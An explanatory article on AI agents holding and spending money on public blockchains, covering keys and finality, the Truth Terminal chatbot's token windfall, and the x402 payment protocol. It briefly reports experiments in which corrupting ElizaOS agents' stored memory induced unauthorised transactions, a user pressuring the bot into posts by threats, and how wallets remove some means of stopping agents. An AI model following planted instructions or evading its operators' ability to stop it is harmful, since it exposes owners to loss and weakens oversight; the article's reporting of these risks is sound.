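# AI agents on permissionless systems: holding money, paying and publishing without human gatekeepers

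## What permissionless systems let software do

A permissionless system is a network that anyone can use without an administrator's approval, as long as they follow its technical rules. Public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples. Each keeps a ledger, which is a shared public record. Anyone can add valid entries to it, and no single party can delete them. People use these ledgers mainly to hold and transfer digital money, and AI agents now use them too. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by using tools, for example to search the web, run code or make a payment.

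Software moved money long before blockchains existed, but only through accounts that banks had opened for identified people or firms. Banks are gatekeepers, meaning people or organisations that can refuse or reverse an action, and so are platforms and web hosts in publishing. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, proposed the first public blockchain so that two parties could pay each other without a financial institution between them. Nakamoto was writing about merchants and their customers, but the design works just as well for programs because of how the network recognises an owner.

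### Keys, signatures and finality

To create an Ethereum account, a program picks a random number as the private key and computes a public key from it. It then hashes the public key (scrambles it into a fixed-length string) and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address. Nobody can work back from the public key to the private one. Creating an account this way costs nothing, according to Ethereum's documentation page *Ethereum accounts*, and the program doesn't have to apply to anyone.

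The money at an address is an entry on the ledger, and its owner holds only the private key. Anyone with the key, or a copy of it, controls the assets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset, like cash, and contrasts it with the access codes of ordinary web services, which the provider can limit or revoke. A wallet is software or hardware that keeps private keys and signs with them. Giving an agent a wallet means letting it call the signing function.

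To make a payment, the wallet creates a transaction with the recipient, the amount, the fee offered and a counter that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice, then signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature against the sender's address without seeing the key. The page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, also from Ethereum's documentation, describes the next steps. The wallet sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that run the network. The node checks that the signature is valid and that the balance covers the payment, then forwards the transaction to other nodes, which add it to their lists of pending transactions. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to assemble a new block of transactions. Validators are participants who have each deposited at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as security for good conduct. The other validators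 re-run the block's transactions and vote on the block.

The payment becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all deposited ether have voted for the stretch of the chain that contains it. This takes about 12.8 minutes, according to Linea's *Transaction finality*. Linea, a faster network that settles its records on Ethereum, gives its users a provisional confirmation after about a second. To undo a final block on Ethereum, attackers would have to lose at least a third of all deposited ether.

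Bitcoin has no such threshold. Its nodes compete to solve a computational puzzle and accept the chain with the most work behind it, so a payment becomes harder to reverse as more blocks follow it, but never impossible to reverse. If honest nodes find the next block with probability p and an attacker with a smaller probability q, an attacker z blocks behind has a (q/p)^z chance of ever catching up. Nakamoto also allows for blocks that the attacker prepares in secret while the recipient waits. A recipient who tolerates a risk of 0.1% must then wait for 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 blocks at 30%, and 340 blocks at 45%. An attacker with half the power or more always succeeds eventually. Even then, it can only take back its own recent payments, because it cannot forge another owner's signature.

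Calling a transaction "final" therefore relies on an assumption about the voters. *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, describes the double spend as the classic failure, in which voters support two transactions that spend the same coin.

None of these checks concerns who or what produced the signature. Testing for a human would require a gatekeeper to judge the evidence. Another reason the designers left identity out is that, where strangers can join freely, one participant can create thousands of false identities to outvote the rest. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Bitcoin therefore weights votes by computing power, and Ethereum weights them by deposited ether. Nakamoto's nodes "do not need to be identified", and neither do the people or programs whose payments they process.

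### Contracts, fees and stablecoins

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when a transaction calls it. It has an address and can hold assets, but it has no private key, so its code alone determines what may leave the account. On Ethereum, nobody can change that code after deployment, although the code may give an administrator special powers. A contract cannot start by itself, so an outside account has to send the transaction that triggers it.

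Every validator on a blockchain repeats every computation, so Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, to limit how much computation users request. The sender pays a base fee, which the protocol destroys, and a tip to the validator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), reports that networks which bundle many transactions into a single proof can cut Ethereum's fees by up to 99%. Heavy computation still has to happen off the blockchain. A large language model cannot practically run inside a smart contract, so an agent's wallet may be on the blockchain while the agent itself runs on somebody's server.

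A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The two best known are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Both companies can freeze their tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, finds that agents pay mostly in stablecoins because they need prices that do not move with ether or bitcoin.

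### One dollar by bank and by blockchain

Suppose an agent owes a seller $1 for a piece of data. To pay by bank in the United States, it needs an account. The federal rule in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires banks to run a written identification programme, and FDIC guidance lists the minimum a bank must obtain before opening an account: a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth. An agent cannot supply these on its own behalf, so it must use an account belonging to a person or company, and the bank may turn that applicant away.

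The payment order then goes from the payer's bank to a clearing operator, either the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, which sorts it and forwards it to the seller's bank. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, estimates in *How ACH Payments Work* that 80% of payments settle within one banking day. The payer's bank can decline to send the dollar, and the seller's bank can send it back.

The dollar can also be returned after settlement. Under Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the sending side has five banking days to request a reversal, for specific errors only, and the receiving bank doesn't have to process it. Consumer law goes further, as *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains. A consumer can report a wrong or unauthorised transfer up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. The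 bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days (90 in some cases) if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. If the customer denies having authorised the payment, the bank has to prove otherwise. However, the bank may withhold up to $50 of the provisional credit when it has reason to think that an unauthorised transfer took place, so a customer disputing a single dollar may get no provisional credit.

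To pay the same dollar in USDC on Ethereum, the agent first generates a key, which gives it an address without anyone's permission. Somebody must then send it one USDC token and a little ether for the fee. If these come from an exchange, a business that trades crypto for ordinary money, the exchange can refuse the sale. The agent then signs a call to the USDC contract that moves the token to the seller's address. The node that receives this call may decline to forward it, but the agent can try another node or run its own. A validator may leave the payment out of a block, but a different validator probably has the next turn 12 seconds later, so keeping the payment out for long would require a large share of the validators to cooperate. Circle has more power to stop the payment, because the transfer fails if Circle has frozen the agent's address.

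The payment is final within about 13 minutes, after which neither the agent, the seller's bank, nor any one validator can reverse it. If the agent paid the wrong address, it can get the dollar back only if the recipient chooses to return it. Circle could still freeze the token at the recipient's address, which would stop the recipient from using it but would not return it to the agent. The seller has to go through one more gatekeeper to convert the token into bank money.

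A blockchain payment thus still has a gatekeeper at each end and, because the payment is in a dollar stablecoin, another in the middle, the stablecoin's issuer, Circle. Paying in ether would remove Circle but expose both sides to changes in ether's price. Either way, no bank has a duty to investigate a complaint. Nakamoto argued that banks have to mediate disputes because they can reverse payments, and that merchants who fear reversals ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need. Making payments irreversible removes that reason to ask who is paying, but also removes the remedy for a mistake.

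### What an agent adds to a trading bot

Simple programs have used blockchains for years. A typical trading bot watches a price and sends an order when a condition is met. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents are new because they combine planning, tool use and natural language with the ability to pay and to work across many systems. A conventional trading algorithm usually runs inside one institution, follows one strategy, and trades through brokers or exchanges. An agent told to value a cargo of copper could decide that it needs price data, compare sellers, buy from one of them, and pay a second service to check the result, all without its owner naming either seller. In practice, most agents have less freedom. Wu notes that most deployments come with spending limits and a set list of approved actions.

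Software's intelligence is a poor indicator of how much is at stake. Gong's definition of agent finance excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations, but may include a simple script with authority over a wallet.

An agent that reads web pages and messages may encounter instructions planted by strangers, a weakness that a price-watching bot does not have. Allen and colleagues describe experiments by Patlan and colleagues on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that manage crypto assets, in which corrupting the agents' stored memory could induce them to make unauthorised transactions. A language model's output also varies from one run to the next, while a ledger permanently executes any valid transaction it receives. Combining the two technologies naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", said Ari Juels of Cornell Tech, who edited the IC3 survey with Giulia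 Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University, in the University of Bern's announcement.

### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Whoever administers an ordinary server can read its memory, and so can copy an agent's private key or alter the agent. Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this by providing a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that shields code and secrets from the machine's owner. Most phones have one, for instance to protect the data used to recognise the owner's face. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now build TEEs into data-centre chips, and Allen and colleagues report that using one slows a small language model by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. A program can generate its private key inside a TEE and never reveal it to the person who rents the machine.

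The protection has known gaps. Current server designs guard against hostile software but not against someone with physical access to the machine, and an attack called TEE.Fail exploited this by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Some flaws can be exploited through software alone. ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in how certain Intel processors handled leftover data, let an attacker who already controlled the machine's operating system extract secrets this way. A shielded area also can't prevent the computer's owner from turning it off.

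Remote attestation is a signed statement from trusted hardware that identifies the code it is running. The statement contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the code. Anyone can compare this hash with that of a published program and conclude that the unaltered program produced a given output. If the developers keep their code secret, outsiders learn only that some fixed program is running, without learning what it does.

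### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

In their survey, Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, which the survey terms intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call smart contracts autonomous because outsiders can hardly tamper with them, censor them or shut them down, which is execution autonomy. A contract that swaps one token for another has a good deal of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy, while the reverse is true of a capable agent on a rented server. Companies that build wallets and payment protocols for agents often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because it can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues count this among the misconceptions of their field and attribute it to the word's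 double meaning.

With a wallet, an agent can trade and pay automatically, without a human's approval at each step. The wallet does not make the model more intelligent, and the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and keeps it running, can switch off the server as easily as before.

Automation does not depend on blockchains either, since software can send instructions to banks and card networks. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 75% of UK financial firms already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. The IC3 researchers' verdict on wallets is more persuasive than the same verdict from a bank would be, because they have no obvious interest in playing down blockchains. Industry partners help fund IC3, and Juels is also chief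 scientist of Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

Allen and colleagues concede that blockchain payment systems can offer neutrality, which means treating an agent's transaction the same as a person's, and censorship resistance, which means that a valid transaction gets onto the ledger even when some participants want to keep it off. In their view, these are merits of the payment system that may not benefit agents in particular.

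That last judgement looks too cautious. A person rejected by one bank can apply to another, but an agent without an identified owner fails the same check at every bank. Gong gives this as the reason to expect agent finance to develop first on blockchains. In conventional finance, somebody has to take a program through account opening, identity screening and the allocation of liability before it can be a counterparty, whereas blockchain protocols already deal with addresses controlled by software. Gong adds that this does not make blockchains safer. Allen and colleagues come close to the same view in their summary, which lists escape from the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance among the promises of agent payments. A wallet therefore removes one means of stopping an agent, because no bank can close the account, though others remain.

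An agent can still be stopped by other means, sometimes by accident. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase, Robinhood and other crypto platforms within minutes, as Wu recounts, but no cloud failure that year halted Bitcoin or Ethereum. An agent that reaches the ledger through a company's servers, or runs on a model that a company hosts, depends on those companies even if the ledger is resilient.

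### Three questions about any agent with money

Claims that agents "own" or "earn" money are easier to judge when we know who controls the key, who can stop the agent, and who is responsible for what it does.

The public ledger does not show who holds an agent's key, because a signature looks the same whoever made it. A developer may hold the key and approve each payment, or the agent's program may hold it while the developer keeps a copy. Several parties may each hold a share of the key, with a minimum number required to sign together. The key may also exist only inside trusted hardware. Algithami sorts the ways of connecting agents to blockchains into five patterns, from agents that only read the ledger to groups of agents that work together, and lists delegated execution separately from autonomous signing.

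One party can control an agent's key while another has the power to stop the agent. A cloud provider can shut down the agent's program without having access to its money, and Circle can freeze the agent's USDC without touching the program. If the only copy of the key is in the machine's memory, shutting the agent down may also make its assets inaccessible.

Responsibility is the least settled of the three. Wu writes that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but are hard to apply when an anonymous developer releases one onto infrastructure that no single firm runs. In the United States, financial regulation of crypto has applied mainly to businesses that exchange it for ordinary money, and an agent that pays other agents directly may never deal with one. Enforcement targets an operator, and Allen and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whom it would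 reach if no human directs the agent's transactions.

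## Truth Terminal, a chatbot that came to hold a fortune

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on X. In October 2024 it became known as the first AI agent millionaire because of a joke cryptocurrency that a stranger had named after one of its posts. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has spoken openly about how he runs it, so we can tell fairly well who held its keys, who could stop it and who was legally responsible for it.

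### The model and the grant

In early 2024, Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other and published thousands of their conversations. In one, the models invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey then tried to make a copy of himself by fine-tuning (further training) an open model, Llama 70B, on his own exchanges with Claude. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires, a coding error filled the training data with remarks by Ayrey that had made Claude refuse a request. The resulting model was crude, attention-seeking and fixated on goatse.

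The model produces text commands, such as an instruction to post a given sentence, and a program carries them out on X. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of the account to 17 June 2024 and describes the posting as autonomous, but Ayrey describes a larger role for himself. In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions", meaning that he steers the model by choosing which of its possible continuations to pursue. In July 2024, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, he said that its "tweets are its own" but that he filtered them before posting. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) that Ayrey took out racism, left in sexual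 content and picked the posts that the bot would reply to.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the account that July and asked what it would do with some money. The model's replies listed a processor of its own, "financial security" and a "token of appreciation" for its creator, and mentioned launching a cryptocurrency. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted. Ayrey confirmed at the time that he had created the wallet, according to DL News. Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional research grant to the bot "and its creator".

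Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) concludes that Andreessen had simply funded a person, and that both men played along with the better story that he had funded a bot. Andreessen's wording mostly supports this. His firm, a16z, calls the bot an autonomous chatbot on a podcast page, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), but its list of grant recipients in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* credits Ayrey with work on "semi-autonomous agents".

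### The GOAT token

At 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024, the account posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user told it about a new token of that name, GOAT. At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the token and would buy any. Twelve minutes later, it replied that it endorsed the token.

Neither Ayrey nor the model created GOAT. An anonymous developer appears to have launched it on Pump.fun, a website for making tokens on the Solana blockchain, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*. Another X user invited the bot to post a Solana address so that people could send it GOAT, and the account posted one. It soon held about 1.93 million tokens. Lazar calculates that they were worth $1 million when the price first reached $0.52, around 20 October. The price then plunged because somebody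 took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It recovered, but the episode suggests that people bought GOAT partly because they believed a machine was writing them.

GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Dodge. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so holders could never have withdrawn that much.

The timeline in the LessWrong reconstruction supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that all this proves AI can manipulate markets. The model came up with GOAT's name and wrote the endorsement, and its endorsements moved prices. Another token, Russell, rose 30% within hours of one. But a person created GOAT, Ayrey asked for the endorsement, and people, along with some trading bots, did the buying.

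Ayrey disclosed on 21 October that he held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth more than $800,000 that week. He had received the tokens as gifts and had not traded them. In a statement quoted by IQ.wiki, he wrote that using his inside knowledge to trade "goes against my integrity and broader mission". Nobody has established how much the anonymous developer made.

Other promoters copied the method, creating thousands of tokens in the bot's honour and sending samples to its wallet in the hope of a mention. Anyone can send tokens to a public address without the owner's consent, so the wallet filled up without any decision by Ayrey or the model. By January 2025 it held more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). More than half of that value was in one token, BORI. Selling any of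 these holdings quickly would have sharply lowered their prices.

The attention also led a hacker to target Ayrey. One X user got Truth Terminal to post about a token by threatening to put the bot in a bath with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's contact with crypto promoters.

### A foundation to hold the assets

Many people tried to talk the bot into sending them money. Lazar points out that this was futile, because the model could act only through Ayrey. Human control of the keys protected the money but left Ayrey with a legal problem. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* explains that the law does not recognise software as an owner, so the tokens counted as his personal property. He could have owed tax on the paper value of tokens that he had not asked for and could not easily sell. The model also could not sign a contract to hire a developer or rent a server.

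Ayrey announced in October 2024 that he would move the wallets to a trust or similar legal entity. In January 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the wallets and the intellectual property, with human custodians who can enter into contracts for the bot. He also assembled a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. He described the arrangement as a short-term guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). But unlike a child under guardianship, Truth Terminal is not a legal person, so it owns nothing in law and cannot go to court, whereas a child can own property and a court can remove a guardian who misuses it.

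People made every reported decision in the foundation's first large sale. In early January Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the wallets without upsetting the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for 15 million Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, and completed the sale privately on 21 January. They spent the proceeds on GOAT, then trading at about $0.32, down from $0.85 in October.

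The bot was still running in March 2025, when Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, had it talking with invited guests in a private forum. Orb's blockchain browser page *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History* identifies one of the project's wallets as a multisig, a wallet that can require several keyholders to approve a payment. This protects against the theft of one person's key, but people still sign the payments.

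The current value of the holdings is hard to establish. The study *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) recorded only $17,485 under the bot's management at the end of November 2025. That figure may cover only what was left in one wallet, because Ayrey's team had moved assets to new addresses. The earlier figure of $43 million was no more reliable, since nobody had offered to pay that much for the holdings.

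### The study of 1,900 projects

The same study is the best evidence on whether Truth Terminal is typical. Its three authors all work for or with crypto companies (Pantera Capital and Ava Labs), so they have no obvious motive to make the field look bad. The Defiant's report on the study, *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, cites more than 1,900 projects, $191.7 million in combined losses for token holders, and 81.4% of gains going to the top 1%. These figures are all in the paper, but they describe different groups of projects.

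Yu et al. started with 1,900 AI-tagged tokens that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, along with 182 venture-funded entities.

Of the projects, 1,035 qualified as investment agents, meaning that they used blockchain finance, existed mainly for investment and advertised their use of AI. The researchers picked 10 of these for close study, favouring the largest of each type, and they say the sample is not statistically representative.

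The finding about autonomy rests on those 10 projects and on interviews with the teams behind two popular agent-building platforms, ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol. Only three of the 10 actively traded with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies such as earning interest, and five, including Truth Terminal, gave advice or simulated trades. Four had public wallet addresses, but even for those, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the software had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. This leaves autonomy unproven, but it does not show that humans were doing the trading. The interviews also suggest that autonomy was limited. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, and its team said that few had advanced execution abilities. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, though newer models have since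 surpassed the ones it was judging in many other tasks.

The profit and loss figures come from a third group, 11 Solana projects that include Truth Terminal. Their tokens had passed through 925,323 wallets. The researchers inferred each wallet's purchases and sales from daily changes in its balance, matched each sale with the earliest tokens bought, and added the paper profit or loss on the tokens still held. By the end of February 2026, the wallets were down $191.7 million in total, after being up by more than $2 billion at the peak. About 62% of them had lost money.

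Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets gives a loss of about $166 million for Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 1% of the wallets, and about $26 million for the other ten projects combined. The 81.4% is the share of gains that went to the top 1% of *profitable* wallets, or 2,590 out of 259,016. Those 2,590 are less than 0.3% of all the wallets in the study, so gains were even more concentrated than the headline figure suggests.

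The method cannot distinguish a gift from a purchase because it relies on daily balances. It treats a wallet that received free tokens as having bought them at that day's price. Ayrey's GOAT would therefore look like an investment, and a later fall in price would look like a loss.

GOAT's holders were $24.1 million ahead as a group, and only one other project of the 11 showed a collective gain. Even so, 54% of GOAT's holders lost money, and the top 1% of winners took 78% of the profits. Truth Terminal's own treasury lost money over the same period, which illustrates the paper's broader point that an agent's results have little to do with its token holders' results. A token's price depends mostly on when people buy and how much attention it gets.

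Truth Terminal is fairly typical in this respect. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites an analysis by Ante of 306 projects, in which 44% were agents driven by memes and sentiment and 13% were for trading and analytics. Truth Terminal's creator has disclosed more about his own role than is typical.

### Was human custody only an early stage?

Ayrey replies to the sceptics that custody was always meant to be temporary. The foundation's ultimate goal is to make the bot an autonomous entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Yu and colleagues take a similar view of the field as a whole, reading their results as signs of an immature market rather than a flawed idea.

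The reply is plausible, partly because some of the technology already exists. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes putting an agent's email and Twitter credentials inside trusted hardware and offering remote attestation as proof. Some later agents have kept their wallet keys in such hardware too. But a stated plan to hand over control is not evidence that anyone will.

Better evidence would be a record of transactions that the custodians could not have made or blocked themselves. Yu and colleagues suggest attestation, signed records of each step, and logs that link an agent's decisions to its trades. The logs matter as much as the keys because a person can still steer an attested program with a well-timed question, as Ayrey did when he asked about GOAT. Observers would also need to know who can replace the code, and to see the custodians' powers shrink over time. Little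 of this was available by October 2026, when *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reported that traders still had very little evidence of whether a given agent follows its own rules.

In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of an AI company proposed a trial of a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a recognised legal identity would give courts a defined party to hold responsible and liable for damages. If legislators created this form, it might let an agent's assets belong to something other than its creator or a foundation, but it would not by itself end human control of the wallet keys.

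## How an agent pays for a web service with x402

People did Truth Terminal's buying and selling, but an agent that buys things itself needs sellers who accept money from software, often in amounts too small for a card payment. x402 is a protocol, or shared set of technical rules, that lets a web server request payment and a program pay within the same exchange of messages.

The name x402 comes from 402, one of the numbered codes that web servers send with their replies, such as 404 for a missing page. The 1997 HTTP standard reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for future use, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The code went unused for more than two decades because no payment system could handle very small charges.

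In May 2025, *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) presented Coinbase's plan to revive the HTTP 402 status code. It credited an earlier company, 21.co, which had tried small bitcoin payments but needed payment channels that were expensive to open and close. By 2025, a transaction cost about a cent on newer networks such as Base, which Coinbase runs and which, like Linea, settles its records on Ethereum. The launch post promised that agents would buy data, event tickets and computing time by themselves. An agent meant to cover its own running costs, such as Automaton, would need to make such purchases.

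The buyer need not be an AI agent, however. Reppel and colleagues also list humans and simple scripts among the possible buyers.

### One call at a tenth of a cent

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast from a server that charges $0.001 per call. The exchange, as x402's *Facilitator* page describes it, goes like this:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of payment options. Each option gives the price, the address to pay, and the token and network to use.
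3. The agent picks an option and signs an authorisation to transfer 0.001 USDC to that address.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed authorisation.
5. The server checks the authorisation itself or asks a facilitator to do so. A facilitator is a service that submits a signed payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The server prepares the forecast.
7. The facilitator submits the authorisation and waits for the blockchain to confirm the transfer.
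8. The server sends the forecast with a receipt for the payment.

The authorisation follows *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a standard proposed five years before x402 and also known as EIP-3009. Each authorisation specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, and the earliest and latest times for the transfer. It also includes a random number that the payer may use only once. When the facilitator submits the authorisation, the USDC contract moves the money only if the time, the number and the signature are all valid. The signature also covers the contract's address and the network's identification number, so nobody can reuse a copy on another blockchain.

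Ordinary Ethereum transactions carry a counter that makes them go through in order, so one stuck payment can hold up the rest. The random numbers avoid this, so an agent can sign many payments at once.

The facilitator never holds the money, and it cannot change the amount or the recipient, because any change would invalidate the signature. It also pays the transaction fee, so the agent needs no ether.

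Each side still takes a small risk. The server does the work in step 6 before it has the money. If the agent empties its wallet in the meantime, the transfer fails and the server isn't paid for that work, although it can withhold the result. The agent pays before it receives anything, so a dishonest server could take the $0.001 and return nonsense.

Software bugs add to these risks. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed problem reports from 117 software projects that combine agents with blockchains, and found nine about settling payments. In one, a server checked the payment authorisation and did the work but never collected the money. In another, a server rejected a valid payment. On the Solana blockchain, a buyer could submit the same payment several times before the network confirmed it, and get several results for the price of one. x402's standard software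 now keeps a record of recent payments for two minutes and rejects duplicates, but a seller who settles payments without a facilitator has to build this protection separately.

### When the payment costs more than the purchase

Jin and colleagues give 2.9% plus $0.30 as a standard American rate for online card payments. At that rate, the fee on the $0.001 forecast would be just over 30 cents, or 300 times the forecast's price.

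x402 is far cheaper, but a tenth of a cent is a very low price even for a blockchain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimated the network fees on Base, mainly from a sample of 39 payments. Their central figure works out at about $0.0026 per payment, and their range at roughly $0.0007 to $0.004. The facilitator would therefore spend about two and a half times the price of the forecast to collect the money for it, and even the lowest estimate would take up 70% of the price.

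| Price of the purchase | Card fee | Card fee relative to price | x402 network fee relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.30 | 300 times | 2.6 times |
| $0.055 | $0.30 | 5.5 times | 4.7% |
| $1 | $0.33 | 33% | 0.26% |
| $10 | $0.59 | 5.9% | 0.03% |

The second row uses the average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues found in July 2026. At that price, x402 is practical but a card is not. A card can cost less if the buyer plans to return. For example, an agent's owner could prepay $10 by card for 10,000 forecasts, with a single fee of 59 cents. Paying for each forecast separately through x402 would cost about $26 in network fees.

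Sellers can also group small charges on x402. According to Coinbase's documentation, a seller can ask the buyer to authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer used, or can settle a batch of payments later. Few sellers had taken up the first option by June 2026. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, but 185 of them named the same address, which had never received a payment on Base.

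x402 therefore best suits a buyer who wants something once, or small things from many sellers. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of Firecrawl, which collects text from websites for $0.01 per query. Firecrawl also takes cards, but x402 lets a developer or an agent try it without a subscription. Levine bought the data for the article this way, for $0.47 in total.

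Nobody has yet measured how much this convenience is worth. Allen and colleagues ask the industry to quantify the advantage over centralised payment systems, since it has mostly shown only that such payments are possible.

### Gatekeepers that go and gatekeepers that stay

A program needs only a crypto wallet to pay through x402, according to Cloudflare, which offers x402 tools to websites. To buy data in the usual way, a program needs an account with the seller and an API key, which is a password that the program uses and the seller can revoke. Opening the account may involve a card and therefore a bank's identity check.

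Circle can still freeze the agent's USDC. The facilitator can refuse to submit a payment but cannot redirect it. The seller can use another facilitator or deal with the blockchain directly, so a refusal matters most when many sellers depend on the same company. Many depend on Coinbase, which handled 63.5% of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. Circle also runs two facilitators, so the company that can freeze the token may also be the one that submits the payment.

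Some of the paperwork has moved from the buyer to the seller. A seller who uses Coinbase's facilitator needs a Coinbase account, because Coinbase requires an API key for requests to its developer services. The buyer remains anonymous to both the seller and Coinbase. x402 does not identify the agent's owner or show what the owner allowed it to buy. Signed shopping mandates and registers such as ERC-8004 are attempts to provide that information.

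Coinbase no longer owns the protocol. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, announced an x402 Foundation to take it over. The new body began operating on 14 July with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). They include Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe, whose payment systems x402 might undercut. The foundation wants the protocol to support cards as well as stablecoins.

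Under the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a premier member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one person to the governing board. The limit is 20 premier members unless the board raises it, and 17 had joined by July. The 18 general members, who pay $25,000 to $75,000 depending on size, share one seat. The board controls the budget but has no power over technical decisions, which belong to a separate project with its own charter.

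Coinbase has one of the board's 18 votes, but it has much more influence in practice because it runs the largest facilitator, the main catalogue where agents look for sellers, and the Base blockchain. A foundation can stop one company from rewriting the rules in its own favour, but it cannot make sellers use a different facilitator.

### How to count payments that carry no label

Supporters of x402 have often measured its success by the number of payments. When the project released version 2 in December 2025, it cited more than 100 million payments in a few months, for things ranging from data to computing time. To find out what such a number means, Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base in the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

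The payments were hard to identify because the 402 request and reply pass between the agent and the server, off the blockchain. The ledger records only a USDC transfer with a signed authorisation, and other software makes such transfers too. The researchers started with all 140.3 million such transfers in the period, worth $772 million, and kept those submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. That left 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. Counting every USDC transfer sent by the addresses that submit these payments would have given a total of $42 billion, because those addresses also handle unrelated business.

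Ling and colleagues then identified who had paid. The facilitator submits the transaction, so the ledger lists the facilitator's address as the sender, and counting senders would give only 129 customers. The USDC contract also records who signed each authorisation, so they took the signer as the payer and checked that the money had left the signer's address. They found 491,587 paying addresses and 116,781 receiving addresses.

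Addresses are free to create, so these addresses could belong to half a million customers or to a handful. Investigators of fake trading usually look for payments at regular intervals, identical amounts, and groups of wallets funded from the same source. These signs are not much use here because a genuine agent is a program that may pay at regular intervals, it pays the same listed price each time, and its wallet provider may fund thousands of other wallets from one account.

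Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group. They mapped the x402 payments, the earlier transfers that funded the payers, and the later transfers that emptied the sellers' addresses. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or an improbable pattern in their addresses. Exchanges and other large services did not count as a shared source, because they send money to many unrelated people. The researchers then sorted every payment by where it began and ended.

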